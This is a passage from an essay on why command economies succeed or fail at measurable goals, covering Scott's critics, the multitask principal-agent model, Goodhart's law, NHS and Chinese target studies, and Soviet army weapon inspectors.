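Force was not enough in 1918, when armed bands faced villages they didn't understand and the government eventually retreated. The government got much further in the 1930s, once it had farms with known fields, appointed managers and registered members. This is some evidence that legibility added to what force could do, but it isn't conclusive, because the state was also much stronger by then and was no longer fighting a civil war.

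### Is it just Hayek, and are the cases rigged?

The economist Brad DeLong (1999), in *Seeing One's Intellectual Roots*, agrees with most of Scott's argument but complains that it isn't new. The Austrian economists Friedrich Hayek and Ludwig von Mises had made the same case against central planning decades earlier. Scott mentions Hayek a few times but never cites the essays that make this case, and Mises isn't in the index. DeLong suspects that Scott avoided associating himself with them for fear of sounding like an advocate of unregulated markets.

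The complaint about credit seems fair. But Hayek asked how a society can best use scattered knowledge, and Scott adds that rulers may not be trying to use it. They may prefer a farm that wastes local knowledge if they can take grain from it more easily. This part of his account matters most for explaining what command can achieve.

DeLong makes a stronger case against Scott's claim that big business simplifies the world as destructively as the state does. He points out that practical skill is everywhere in modern companies, from the supermarket cashier's flick of the wrist at the scanner to an airline pilot's hours in a simulator. He argues that firms that try to do without such skill usually fail and are replaced, and that people buy tasteless tomatoes because they are cheap.

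Scott's reply, so far as he has one, is that for capitalists "simplification must pay". That concedes much of the point, because Soviet farms had no such check. His own chapter includes an example of it at work. Thomas Campbell's 95,000-acre wheat farm in Montana, founded in 1918 on much the same industrial principles, cost the financier J. P. Morgan $1 million within a few years. It struggled on until Campbell died in 1966, but nobody forced other American farmers to copy it, whereas collective farms were a national system for sixty years.

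The other common objection is that Scott picked failures. In *Book Review* on Slate Star Codex, the blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander writes that he "basically admits to stacking the dice". Alexander reads Scott as conceding that people in unplanned old cities died young of cholera, that scientific farming hugely raised yields and that standard weights protected peasants from cheating lords. Modern timber plantations also seem to do well. Alexander adds the Meiji Restoration, in which Japan's rulers quickly and successfully remade their society. He notes that most of Scott's good examples concern farming or the resettlement of villagers, and finds it unclear when one should trust local knowledge over experts. DeLong similarly asks why the book opens with German forestry and not with England's agricultural revolution, where systematic experiments produced a sustainable way to farm.

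Scott claims that all four of his conditions are necessary for a full-scale disaster, so a success like Meiji Japan can't refute him. But his cases are all disasters, so they can't show how often the same four conditions turn out well. Alexander also suggests a cause that isn't on Scott's list. Officials in Tanzania imposed a whole system at once, whereas Western farmers adopted new methods a few at a time and could see how each one worked.

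Scott's concessions about spacecraft and flood control show that he knew of successes, but they also make his theory less useful for prediction. The book gives no firm way to tell whether a new kind of project will turn out more like an aircraft factory or more like a good meal.

Scott's comparison of crops is less open to the charge that he chose only countries where everything went wrong. Wheat and vegetables grew under the same government, often in the same village and tended by the same people, yet wheat did much better than vegetables on the collective fields. The differences in incentives and priority between the two crops still matter.

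The political scientist Henry Farrell, in Programmable Mutter's *High Modernism made our world*, thinks Scott was much better at criticism than at offering an alternative, since hardly anyone, peasants included, wants to go back to a world run on peasant knowledge. He also asks whether machine learning might capture some of the practical skill that written rules leave out, a question he regards as open. A language model simplifies the text it learned from, but it isn't a set of rules. If such systems could notice and adjust as the raspberry grower does, a central authority could direct more kinds of work than Scott thought possible, though it would still need some way to tell whether the work was any good.

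## Why unmeasured work is neglected: the model and its tests

A Soviet steel ministry that pursued tonnage and neglected special sections was responding sensibly to its incentives. When superiors measure and reward only some parts of a job, subordinates shift effort to those parts from the others, which economists call the multitask problem. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom 1991) presents a short mathematical model of the problem, which also shows when it should not arise.

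Their opening example is an American argument about paying teachers by their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected them to stop teaching curiosity, creative thinking and writing to drill whatever the tests covered, and preferred a flat salary. Both sides could be right, since a teacher might well work harder and teach worse.

### The model

A principal, such as a ministry, wants work from an agent, such as a factory manager. The agent spends *t₁* hours on a task that the principal can measure and *t₂* hours on one that it can't. The work is worth *B(t₁, t₂)* to the principal. The agent's tiredness and lost leisure, *C(t₁ + t₂)*, depend only on total hours, so an hour on one task is as tiring as an hour on the other.

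The principal sees only a signal, *x = t₁ + ε*, and not the hours themselves. The term *ε* is random error with variance *σ²*. The principal pays a wage of *β + αx*, where *β* is the fixed part and *α* is the strength of the incentive. If *α* is zero, the agent is on a plain salary.

The agent dislikes having his income depend on luck, to a degree *r*. In money terms, his position is worth:

*β + αt₁ − C(t₁ + t₂) − ½rα²σ²*

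Changing *β* only moves money between the two parties. The best contract therefore maximises their joint gain, *B − C − ½rα²σ²*, given that the agent will choose the hours that suit him best.

Suppose first that the measured task is the whole job. The agent works until one more hour would cost him as much as it pays, so *α = C′*. The best incentive is then:

*α = B′ / (1 + rσ²C″)*

*B′* is the value of one more hour, and *C″* is how quickly the work becomes more tiring. If the measure is perfectly accurate, the agent should get the full value of whatever he adds. Measurement error weakens the best incentive but never reduces it to zero. Economists had trouble explaining why real employers use so much less incentive pay than is optimal under this older theory.

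Adding an unmeasured task changes the answer. An hour on either task is equally tiring, but only an hour on the measured task earns *α*, so for any *α* above zero the agent puts every hour into the measured task. Making the bonus smaller doesn't help, because he works fewer hours but still spends none on the unmeasured task.

If the work is worthless without the unmeasured task, any bonus for the measured task produces nothing of value. On a flat wage, the agent has no reason to prefer either task. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people don't mind working up to some limit, so the agent will divide that much time between the tasks as the principal asks. The result is worth something, so the best bonus is zero. This holds even if the measure is perfectly accurate and the agent is indifferent to risk.

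How strongly the principal should reward a task therefore depends both on how well the principal can measure it and on how well they can measure everything else that competes for the same time. A goal can be a bad candidate for a strong target even when one of its parts has an excellent measure.

### Ten hours of work

Suppose an agent will work 10 hours for a flat wage, and the value of the work is the hours spent on quantity times the hours spent on quality. An even split gives 5 times 5, or 25, which is the most that 10 hours can produce. If the principal pays for quantity alone, the agent spends all 10 hours on it, and the value is 10 times 0, or 0.

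Now suppose that value depends on quantity only. The same bonus is ideal, because 10 hours on quantity is exactly what the principal wants.

In a milder case, value is quantity hours *plus* quality hours. The agent neglects quality as much as before, but this does no harm because the total is 10 however he divides his time. Neglect is ruinous only when more of the measured thing can't make up for the missing part, as when a factory makes more parachutes but none of them open.

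Real workers rarely abandon quality as soon as they are offered a bonus for quantity, since many take some pride in their work or get bored doing one thing. Suppose instead that each ruble of bonus leads a worker to spend two more hours on quantity and one hour less on quality.

| Bonus per hour of quantity | Hours on quantity | Hours on quality | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| 1 ruble | 7 | 4 | 28 |
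| 2 rubles | 9 | 3 | 27 |
| 3 rubles | 11 | 2 | 22 |
| 5 rubles | 15 | 0 | 0 |

A weak incentive is now better than none, because it draws out some extra work, but a strong one is much worse. (Counting the extra effort as a cost would make the best bonus a little smaller.) With an accurate measure, Holmstrom and Milgrom's general formula comes down to:

*α = B₁ − dB₂*

*B₁* and *B₂* are the values of one more hour on the measured and unmeasured tasks, and *d* is the number of hours of unmeasured work that each extra hour of measured work displaces, which is one half in the table. If the two tasks help each other, *d* is negative, and the principal should reward the measured task more strongly than its own value justifies.

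### Which goals suit strong targets

Strong targets suit a goal when little else of value competes with the part being measured. Some goals are like this by nature. For example, a courier who must deliver a sealed parcel by noon has few ways to meet the deadline and still disappoint the customer.

In other cases the principal can prevent the neglect of unmeasured work. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that factories that pay by the piece often also monitor quality carefully. An employer can also split the work, giving the easily measured tasks to one person on a strong bonus and the rest to another on a salary, or forbid activities that would compete for the agent's time.

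Commercial construction contracts often contain incentives for finishing on time, while home remodelling contracts rarely do, even though delays can make a family miserable. Holmstrom and Milgrom think this is because commercial buyers can specify and monitor quality, whereas a homeowner who pays for speed may get careless work. They admit that another plausible explanation is that homeowners keep changing the design, which would soon void any deadline.

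The conclusions depend on several assumptions:

- The agent's aims differ from the principal's. This matters most. An agent who gained as much from good work as the principal did, as copies of one AI system conceivably might, would divide the hours well without any incentive.
- The agent will do some work without a bonus. If he would do nothing on a flat wage, the principal has to choose between lopsided output and none at all.
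- The tasks compete for the agent's time.
- The principal knows what each task is worth. The model therefore leaves out Hayek's knowledge problem.
- The agent can't fake the signal, at least in the basic version.
- Pay rises steadily with measured output, and nothing carries over to the next period. Soviet bonuses jumped at 100 percent of the plan, and a good year could bring a higher target. Nove's "wise director" therefore fulfilled the plan by 105 percent but never by 125.

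### Goodhart's law

The multitask problem is one way Goodhart's law can arise. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, quote the economist Charles Goodhart's original version, in which a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed on it for control purposes". Goodhart was referring to the British government's attempts to control inflation through targets for the money supply.

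The law now covers at least four different mechanisms:

- A ministry that promotes the manager with the best monthly figure is partly selecting for luck, so his next figure will probably disappoint even if nobody cheats (the regressional variant).
- A measure may track the goal over the usual range and fail outside it. Patients are better off if a casualty department gets them through in four hours instead of eight, but not if it gets them through in four minutes (extremal).
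- The measure may be a symptom of success and not a cause. Well-run hospitals may have tidy noticeboards, but ordering every hospital to tidy its noticeboard won't cure anyone (causal).
- People who want something else may exploit the gap between measure and goal, either by moving their effort, as in the multitask model, or by falsifying the number (adversarial).

Only the adversarial variant requires the agents' aims to differ from the principal's. Workers who fully shared their leader's aims could still be misled by a bad measure if nobody noticed that it no longer reflected the goal.

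### Waiting times in England and Scotland

In 2000 the English National Health Service (NHS) began to enforce limits on how long patients could wait for non-emergency admission to hospital. Nobody was to wait more than 18 months by the end of March 2001, and the limit fell in stages to 6 months by December 2005. The government published each hospital's results, could fire managers who missed the target, and gave more freedom to those who did well. The regime became known as "targets and terror", and academics compared it to Soviet planning.

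England's waiting-time targets make an unusually good test, because Scotland shared England's health policy until 1999 and then set its own. Scotland kept a 12-month guarantee, but it did not publish waiting times for each hospital and did little to penalise managers who failed. *Did 'targets and terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2007) compared the change in waits in England with the change in Scotland, which removes the effect of anything that affected both countries equally. It estimated that the English regime cut the number of people waiting over six months by around 20 percent, and the number waiting a year or more by nearly 60 percent. *Naming & Shaming* (Besley, Bevan and Burchardi, 2009) compared England with Wales and also found that the targets shortened waits.

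To test whether hospitals achieved this by neglecting other patients, *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2008) used the same comparison to look at a wider range of outcomes.

| Outcome | Estimated effect of the English regime |
|---|---|
| Average wait | 13 days shorter |
| Wait that 90 percent of patients do not exceed | 55 days shorter |
| Non-emergency admissions | 11 percent higher |
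| Emergency admissions | No clear change |
| Length of stay | No clear change |
| Deaths within 30 days, all admissions | 0.33 percentage points lower |
| Deaths within 30 days, heart attacks | 2.1 percentage points lower |
| Deaths within 30 days, all emergencies | No clear change |

English hospitals treated more people and treated them sooner, with no measured harm to the rest of their work. This does not fit well with the prediction that a strong target ruins whatever it leaves out. Propper and colleagues compared English hospitals and found that death rates were neither higher nor lower at those under more pressure from the target, so the fall in deaths probably had other causes.

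They did find some manipulation. They measured pressure as the share of waiting patients who would pass the limit by the end of the quarter unless the hospital treated them. For each extra percentage point, a hospital admitted just under 1 percent more patients. It also suspended about 2 percent more from the list, which stopped the clock for people supposedly unable to have their treatment yet, and removed nearly 3 percent more. Some of these suspensions and removals may have been honest tidying of old lists. But the death rates cover only patients whom the hospitals treated, so they would not show harm to patients who were removed from the list and never admitted.

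Propper and colleagues suggest several reasons why the damage was small. The government announced the targets years ahead, which gave hospitals time to reorganise, and it was also spending more on health (though the results hold after controlling for resources). Most people agreed that the waits were too long, so staff may have treated the target as a shared mission. That last explanation fits the model well, because doctors who care about their patients have aims closer to the principal's than the model assumes. But unless researchers measure how closely aims agree before the target is introduced, they can use shared goals to explain away any case in which the predicted neglect fails to appear.

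### Ambulances, trolleys and eye clinics

Bevan and Hood looked at a wider set of English health targets over the same period and were much less impressed, though the reported gains were large. The share of patients who spent more than four hours in accident and emergency departments fell from 23 percent in 2002 to 5.3 percent by the spring of 2004. Ambulance services had had a target since 1996 of reaching 75 percent of life-threatening calls within eight minutes, and some had managed only 40 percent. Once the target counted heavily towards their public rating, even the worst services reached nearly 70 percent of these calls in time.

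Some of this was false. Inspectors found that a third of ambulance trusts (the NHS bodies that run the services) had "corrected" their response times. In accurate records, the number of calls falls fairly smoothly as response times get longer, but some trusts had a large spike at eight minutes and suspiciously few calls just after it. Trusts also disagreed about what counted as life-threatening, and the share of emergency calls they put in that category ranged from under 10 percent to over 50 percent.

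Some hospitals kept patients in ambulances outside the building until the staff were confident of seeing them within four hours, which tied up ambulances that other people needed. Others called in extra staff and cancelled operations while officials were measuring. Some put trolleys in hallways and called them beds to meet a target that required hospitals to move emergency patients from trolleys to beds within 12 hours.

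The clearest example of the multitask problem comes from the eye department of a large hospital. The department had a target for how quickly it saw new patients, and met that target by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. Over two years, at least 25 patients lost their vision as a result.

Bevan and Hood point out that when an organisation reports that it has met its target, the centre can't tell which of four things has happened. All may be well. The organisation may have met the target by neglecting unmeasured work. It may have followed the wording of the target but defeated its purpose, as the hospitals with the trolleys did. Or it may have missed the target and hidden the fact. The centre can tell these apart only with a second source of information, and the NHS had no systematic audit of the figures.

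Patient surveys give a rough idea of the size of the gap. In 2004/05, official figures showed that 96 percent of emergency patients were dealt with within four hours, but only 77 percent of patients reported this. That share was up from 69 percent in 2002/03, so care does seem to have become faster. Patients may misremember how long they waited, but there's no obvious reason their memories would have improved in two years.

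These findings conflict less with those of Propper and colleagues than they seem to. Much of Bevan and Hood's evidence came from inquiries and spot checks. It proves that gaming happened, in 7 to 33 percent of the organisations in various studies, but not that patients lost more than they gained. National averages show the net effect well but can hardly detect harm as rare as 25 people going blind. Results on the admission target were also harder to fake than those on the ambulance target, since hospital records give the dates of both the decision to admit each patient and the admission.

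### River stations in China

The Chinese government monitors water quality at several hundred stations along its main rivers. Officials chose the sites in the 1990s, mostly for hydrological reasons, when nobody's career depended on the readings. From 2003 the central government set targets for the readings and used them to help decide which local leaders to promote.

A water-quality station can only detect pollution that flows past it. Local leaders therefore had a strong reason to clean up factories just upstream of a station and very little reason to clean up those just downstream. *Watering Down Environmental Regulation in China*, by He, Wang and Zhang, compares factories upstream and downstream of 161 stations, using data from 2000 to 2007. Because the factories are close together and were similar before 2003, any sharp difference between the two sides of a station is probably due to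 regulation.

Polluting factories just upstream emitted over 57 percent less chemical oxygen demand (COD), a standard measure of organic pollution in water, than those just downstream. The upstream factories' productivity, meaning output from a given amount of labour, capital and materials, was more than 24 percent lower. They had bought more wastewater treatment equipment, which costs money but produces nothing to sell.

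The details are strong evidence that the target caused the productivity gap. The gap appeared only after 2003. It did not exist in industries that pollute little, and it faded within about five kilometres upstream, since pollution from farther away disperses before it reaches the station. It was small and statistically insignificant under city leaders who were close to 57, the age after which they can't normally be promoted. Upstream factories even paid more in pollution fees, though they polluted less.

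The gap was larger at automatic stations than at those where technicians took readings by hand. He and colleagues think local officials could influence the manual readings. Automatic readings, which are harder to fake, seem to have led to more real cleaning, but in the same narrow strip of river. Accurate readings taken in the wrong place can therefore increase the distortion.

All this supports the multitask model, but it doesn't show that the targets failed. Between 2002 and 2007 the average reading improved by more than 0.6 of a grade on a six-grade scale. That figure overstates the improvement in the rivers, because the cleaning took place near the stations. However, national industrial emissions of COD also fell by 27.6 percent from 2000 to 2007, far more than factories next to the stations could have contributed. The targets' share of that fall is unknown, because there is no way to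 observe what would have happened in China without them.

COD was only one of many pollutants that could have been targeted. Chen, Kahn and colleagues argue in *The Consequences of Spatially Differentiated Water Pollution Regulation in China* that the focus on COD in the Yangtze gave local officials little reason to tackle other, more harmful pollutants. They also found that uneven regulation had pushed polluting industry upstream, where its waste damages a longer stretch of river. However, He and colleagues found that factories just upstream of stations also discharged less wastewater in total and probably less ammonia, which had no comparable target. Treatment equipment that removes one pollutant often removes some of another. In the model, this means *d* can be negative, in which case the bonus may benefit the unmeasured task.

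### Roads, vaccines and town halls

The hospital and river studies each follow one set of targets, but the political scientist Dan Honig compared many kinds of work, some much easier to check than others. In *The Power of Letting Go* (2019), he summarises his research on more than 14,000 aid projects, run by nine agencies in 180 countries over 40 years. According to the Center for Global Development's *Penny Wise, Pound Foolish*, he measured each project's success using evaluations of its overall outcome, the country's unpredictability using an index of state fragility, and the freedom of the agency's staff using surveys.

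Agencies that gave their field staff more freedom maintained their performance as countries became less predictable, while other agencies did worse. The difference came mainly from work that was hard to measure. It was clear in projects to improve the management of a transport system, but not in projects to build roads. Honig supports targets, and even payment by results, for roads and vaccines, because someone at a distance can verify the results and they are close to what the agency wants.

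One of his comparisons is between an American and a British aid project in the mid-2000s, both meant to improve local government in South Africa. The American agency sent trainers to teach set topics, such as managing debt, and counted the people who attended. It met its targets, but little changed. One person on the American side said they were counting "bums on seats", and a long-serving manager in one town, which had also received an American adviser, couldn't remember the agency ever being there. The British agency placed advisers in town halls for long periods and let them set their own goals and report on their own performance. Its project achieved only part of what the agency had hoped for, but the South African government used it as a model for a national programme.

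This supports the claim that targets do less harm where results are easy to verify, though the evidence is weaker than in the hospital and river studies. Nobody assigned projects to agencies at random. With only nine agencies, the ones that trusted their staff may also have hired better people or answered to politicians who were less nervous. Local knowledge also matters more in fragile states and goes out of date faster there, so the field staff may have done better because they knew things that headquarters didn't, rather than because they had escaped a distorting target.

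Honig's remedy also depends on the model's most important assumption, that staff are motivated. IGC's *Choices, choices*, a blog post about his book, notes that an agency giving staff more freedom would therefore have to hire more carefully. The British advisers wrote their own goals and then judged their own success. If they hadn't cared much about South African town halls, the same arrangement could have produced even less than the seminars did.

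## How the Soviet army made weapon quality checkable

Honig sorted aid projects by whether someone at a distance could verify the results, as if this depended only on the kind of work. With Soviet weapons, it also depended on how much the buyer would spend on checking. People often list weapons among the goods that suit a command economy because they are easy to count. Soviet factories made 106,888 armoured vehicles between 1941 and 1945, but that count doesn't show how many broke down on the way to the front.

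Harrison and Markevich, in *The Soviet Market for Weapons*, call quality the most important problem in the trade between the army and the arms factories. The army could often see that a gun was bad, but proving it to Stalin's officials took far more time and effort than proving that ten guns were missing. Other defects were hard to detect before the army had paid. Markevich and Harrison note in *Quality, Experience, and Monopoly* (2006) that testing a shell destroys it and that a firing range doesn't reproduce battle conditions well.

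### A contract for a hundred guns

Harrison and Markevich explain the problem with an invented example. A good gun costs 1,000 rubles to make and is worth 1,000 to the army. A poor gun that looks the same costs 500 to make but is worth only 250. The army has 100,000 rubles and orders 100 good guns.

The factory delivers 40 good guns and 60 poor ones, so on paper it has fulfilled its plan for 100 guns. The army has paid 100,000 rubles for guns worth 55,000, of which the good guns account for 40,000 and the poor ones for 15,000. It knows the factory has cheated, but finding another supplier would cost 45,000 rubles. Each poor gun leaves the army 750 rubles worse off, so the factory can deliver at most 60 of them before the army would do better to change suppliers.

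The factory saves 500 rubles on each of the 60 poor guns, or 30,000 in total, while the army loses 45,000. The 15,000-ruble difference is a pure loss, because each poor gun cost 500 rubles to make but is worth only 250 to the army, its only customer.

| Delivery | Cost to the factory | Worth to the army |
|---|---|---|
| 100 good guns, as agreed | 100,000 rubles | 100,000 rubles |
| 40 good guns and 60 poor ones | 70,000 rubles | 55,000 rubles |
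| 55 good guns | 55,000 rubles | 55,000 rubles |
| 62 good guns | 62,000 rubles | 62,000 rubles |
| 70 good guns | 70,000 rubles | 70,000 rubles |

Both sides would prefer 62 good guns to the mixed delivery. The army would gain 7,000 rubles' worth of guns and the factory would save another 8,000 rubles. But delivering 62 guns instead of 100 would be an obvious shortfall, and the army could take the good guns and then report the factory for missing its plan. The bargain is safe for the factory only if the army helps to hide the shortfall.

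In other countries a buyer might take over the supplier or sign a long contract. Stalin ruled out a takeover. In 1927 two senior commanders asked for a say in the arms factories' appointments, plans and investment, and the government refused. Harrison and Markevich think Stalin wanted to keep soldiers and industrialists at odds so that they couldn't combine against him. Long contracts were worthless because officials rewrote every contract each year, and Stalin could break any of them. The law was little help either. A 1933 decree made managers criminally liable for bad products, but it was no longer enforced by 1939.

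Each factory had its own quality inspectors, but they worked for the director, who needed to meet his plan. Markevich and Harrison describe a chief inspector at an armaments factory who refused to pass defective goods without a written order. The director gave him the order and sacked him two months later. At another factory, the chief inspector complained that management settled 99 percent of disputes in favour of production.

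### Officers with the right to refuse

The army put its own people in the factories to check quality. According to Harrison and Simonov's *Voenpriemka* (2000), the army had planned in 1926 to send factory managers no more than 18 "military assistants", who could pass on information but had no power to refuse goods. In February 1930 it created military agents (*voenpredy*) with that power.

The agents could enter any part of a factory at any time and read all its technical records. They could refuse substandard goods and, if necessary, stop production, though not simply to put pressure on the management. A manager who disagreed could appeal to higher authority but had no right to interfere with the agents' work.

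An agent who rejected a poor gun turned a problem of quality into one of quantity. If the agent rejected 60 poor guns, the factory in the example would be 60 short of its plan, which would cost the managers and workers their bonuses and might bring investigators. The army rarely had to prove in court that a gun was bad, and hardly ever tried. Harrison and Markevich found only one case in which an agent took managers to court over substandard goods, and the court doubted the accusations.

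This worked only if the agents were loyal to the army. In the early 1930s many factories set up funds to reward agents, usually according to how much output they accepted, so the agents had a quantity target too. The secret police reported in 1933 that agents were paying less attention to quality as a result. Under new rules in 1934, only the defence ministry would pay them. Factories then offered favours instead, and in 1938 the defence minister had to forbid agents to accept flats, furniture or cars.

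The army also made its agents' jobs attractive. At a meeting of factory inspectors in 1947, one reported that he and his colleagues averaged 400 rubles a month, while the agents' hired staff got 600 and the officers up to 2,000. Another complained that the military team made its decisions in 40 minutes and could spend the rest of the day catching flies and singing songs. He may not have exaggerated much, since the army thought it normal for agents to spend no more than half their time on inspection.

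Markevich and Harrison found only one specific case of attempted bribery, in 1936. They think good pay and short hours may explain this, but they note that many of the relevant files are missing or still secret.

The number of agents and support staff grew from two to three thousand in 1938 to 20,281 by 1940, though the 1938 figure is partly an estimate and the growth may have been slightly less steep. The army clearly thought the agents were worth the money. In 1941, and twice in 1943, it rejected proposals to free officers by merging its separate inspection services, even though the front desperately needed those officers.

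Inspectors also needed a standard to check weapons against. In the early 1930s skilled craftsmen still made many weapons by their own methods, so supposedly identical parts varied and did not always fit together. From 1933 the defence ministry and the industrial ministry pushed factories to work from uniform drawings. Harrison and Simonov write that this was expected to lower costs and make quality easier to enforce. The craftsmen resisted, and the change took much longer than the two years planned. In Scott's terms, the army was making weapons production legible, much as the Prussian foresters had done with their trees.

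### Carbines and shell cases

The agents often used their power to reject weapons. In January and February 1934 the Tula gun factory made 3,000 carbines and offered them to the agents 23,000 times, nearly eight times per gun. The agents accepted only 800. They also refused all 106 of the factory's new machine guns. The party's audit commission blamed "discord" between the managers and the agents. These figures alone don't establish whether the carbines were bad or the agents too fussy, but they show that the agents were willing to leave the army short of guns.

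Better evidence comes from a munitions factory that made 6.6 million shell cases in the first nine months of 1940. The factory's own inspectors scrapped 2.74 percent of them. The military agent saw only the cases they had passed, yet he scrapped a further 10.5 percent, nearly four times as many. Both were checking the same highly standardized product, so the difference probably had less to do with how measurable the cases were than with who paid the inspector.

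The agent may have been throwing away good shell cases to be on the safe side. Managers often accused agents of this, and auditors sometimes agreed. But when one director complained in 1946 that agents were making him destroy good products, a commission from three government bodies found that everything scrapped was substandard.

Refusing goods could also be dangerous. In April 1938, at the height of Stalin's terror, a workshop chief at an aircraft factory wrote to the head of the secret police, accusing a military agent of committing sabotage by rejecting goods. The ministry in charge of the factory investigated, upheld the charge, and added that the agent had links to "enemies of the people".

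One might expect the factories to have learned what the army wanted, so that rejections fell towards zero. But at two armaments factories in 1946 and 1947, agents were still rejecting more than 40 percent of output. Markevich and Harrison offer a small model to explain this. Suppose the army always expects goods a little better than the last batch, by an amount *γ*, and rejects a share *β* of output for each point by which quality falls short. If quality stays the same from batch to batch, the shortfall is always *γ*, so the rejection rate settles at:

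*r = βγ*

The factory would like to supply some minimum quality *q₀*, and raises it by *α* points for each percent of output that the army rejected last time. Quality therefore settles at:

*q = q₀ + αβγ*

For example, if agents expect a 10-point improvement every time and reject 2 percent of output for each missing point, they will reject 20 percent of output indefinitely. If each percent rejected raises quality by 0.2 points, quality will be 4 points above the factory's minimum. If the agents stop rejecting output, quality will fall back to that minimum. On this account, the army had to keep paying inspectors and forgoing the weapons they rejected to maintain quality.

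### How the count became less reliable

The agents were much more relaxed about quantity than about quality, as the example of the 62 guns suggests. Arms factories often reported that they had met a month's plan when they needed another 5 to 20 days to finish. In 1944 an agent and a factory director signed a telegram that put the April plan at 101.5 percent complete, although both knew that part of this was May's output. Senior officials on both sides had already approved it. Military agents had reported only two of the cases of false reporting like this that party auditors uncovered.

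Harrison and Markevich see this as part of a bargain in which the agents overlooked late deliveries in exchange for better weapons. That may be right, but most of their evidence consists of individual cases. A simpler explanation is that the army's supply officers had their own purchasing plans to fulfil, so a false report made them look good too.

Either way, the monthly count became less accurate, even though counting was supposed to be the easy part. Annual totals were not far off, because a factory that counted some of May's output in April had to make it up in May. Similar miscounting happened outside command economies. Markevich and Harrison mention that officials in wartime Britain counted aircraft that were "awaiting flight test", including some that had no wings.

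### Tanks that were good enough

In July 1943 military agents accepted 99 percent of the tanks that Soviet factories supplied, including tanks with defects. Records from tank factory no. 183, which assembled its new plant from equipment evacuated from five cities, show how many defects the agents let through.

| Factory no. 183 | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 | 1945 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted tanks with no defects | 7% | 14% | 29.4% | 49% |
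| Average defects per accepted tank | 3.6 | 2.4 | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| Tanks that agents tested again | 36% | 13.8% | 4.8% | 4.5% |

The agents were still measuring quality but had nearly stopped rejecting tanks permanently. They still sent the worst tanks back for repair and then tested them again. At one large plant in 1943, this happened to more than a fifth of the tanks. Defects at factory no. 183 also fell steadily, which Markevich and Harrison attribute to growing experience, so quality can improve even when the customer accepts nearly everything.

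Harrison and Markevich distinguish two standards. A weapon meets the contract if it has everything the army paid for. It is "good enough" if the army can beat the enemy with it. The T-34 tank and the Katyusha rocket launcher won a deserved reputation for firepower and toughness, although many did not meet the contract.

War can make it sensible to accept a worse weapon. Suppose the army in the example becomes so desperate that a poor gun is worth 600 rubles to it, while a good gun is still worth 1,000. A poor gun costs 500 rubles to make, so buying one is no longer a pure loss. The army would do best to spend its 100,000 rubles on 200 poor guns, which would be worth 120,000. In 1943 party auditors told agents to approve most departures from the standard if rejecting them would delay deliveries to the front.

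The "good enough" standard still let many bad tanks through. Technical faults caused 12 percent of all Soviet tank losses during the war. A senior officer remembered a battle near Stalingrad in which only about 100 of 400 Soviet tanks took part. In the summer of 1942, units at the front reported that one in ten new vehicles from factory no. 183 needed repair, and the agent at the factory thought the units were reporting only a quarter of the defects.

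The leadership wanted to win the war, but the army's 20,000 inspectors could not measure that at the factory. They could only compare a tank with its drawings, which was a проxy for what the army wanted. Harrison and Simonov note that other ministries had goals such as tons of steel or metres of cloth, while the defence ministry's goal, national security, remained a matter of judgement.

### What the army bought

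Soviet weapon quality was measurable partly because the army paid to measure it and could reject weapons that failed. This weakens the claim that command succeeds at measurable goals, because which goals were measurable depended partly on what the leadership cared enough to check. Measurability would still have helped, but as one of the ways priority works rather than as a separate cause.

Soldiers' boots support this reading. They are much easier to inspect than tanks, and the same army bought them and had agents to check them. Yet a 1937 party audit found that at some factories up to half of the boots the agents had accepted were substandard. Each agent had to cover four to six factories or more, whereas some weapons factories had separate teams from as many as five branches of the armed forces. The boots were also made of terrible leather, so better inspection might only have produced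 fewer boots. Still, the army accepted bad boots because it didn't check them properly, even though they were easy to check.

The army's success was also limited to quality. It never got reliable figures for what weapons cost to make, because factories supplied them late or told the agents they were secret. In 1935 one factory charged 123,900 rubles a ton for a chemical that cost at most 70,000 to make. The final price usually covered whatever the factory had spent, including the cost of its rejects. The factory could then sell the rejects on the side, sometimes to the army itself for training.

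Checking also gets harder as products become more complicated. Alexander (1990), in *Perestroika and Change in Soviet Weapons Acquisition*, gives four main reasons for the success of Soviet weapons: ample resources, priority in supply, a cautious approach to design and the defence ministry's privilege of refusing inferior goods. He thought this privilege was becoming less effective by the 1980s, because modern weapons combined electronics, computers and sensors from so many suppliers that the buyer could no longer check them properly.

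### Inspectors for everyone else

Consumers did not get inspectors of this kind until January 1987. For most of Soviet history, they had nobody to demand them. The army was a single customer with a minister close to Stalin, and its soldiers would die if the shells were bad. A shopper who refused a badly made pair of shoes just left them for the next person in the queue. Civilian factories often sent unofficial agents to live near their suppliers and plead for deliveries, but these agents had no legal right to reject goods for poor quality.

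Under Mikhail Gorbachev, the government put independent state inspectors into 1,500 civilian enterprises, which made about a fifth of all industrial output. The CIA's *The Soviet Quality Control Campaign* (1987) covers the campaign's first seven months. The inspectors rejected so many goods that industrial production fell in January and February, although bad weather also contributed. The head of one group of workers wrote that their average earnings had dropped by 30 percent. At an instruments plant in Kazakhstan, none of the truck scales passed inspection, and the employees refused to work.

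Factories soon found ways around the inspectors. One delayed the checks until dark, when defects were harder to see. A plant in Latvia sent rejected bicycles and mopeds to the shops. A television factory persuaded its inspectors to limit the number and types of defects they recorded. One woman in Moscow saved for three years for a colour television with the new state stamp. The set's legs were different lengths, and the screen went blank after an hour and a half.

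The CIA saw some improvement too, though often only in how products looked, and thought it was too early to judge the scheme. Harrison and Simonov, writing later, call it ineffective. They argue that the army's system depended on arms factories having first pick of materials and skilled people, and that not all factories could have first pick. Some civilian plants began to inspect incoming parts and refuse the bad ones, as military agents did in the arms factories. But the CIA noted that suppliers could then send the bad parts to factories that had no inspectors.

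## The rival explanation: priority, a single aim and known technology

The army's inspectors could refuse bad weapons, but the factories they inspected also had first claim on steel, skilled workers and transport. That priority may explain most of the factories' success. People may also manage well under command when they share a single aim, or when their engineers already know that what they are asked to build is possible. None of these explanations relies much on measurement, and each can account for a good deal of the Soviet record.

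### Priority

Ericson (1988), in *Priority, Duality, and Penetration in the Soviet Command Economy*, built a set of small models of how the Soviet economy coped with unexpected shortages and breakdowns. While officials are drawing up a plan, defence competes with other goals and simply carries more weight. Once the year has begun, the defence target becomes a requirement that they must meet at almost any cost. In its simplest form, their problem is then:

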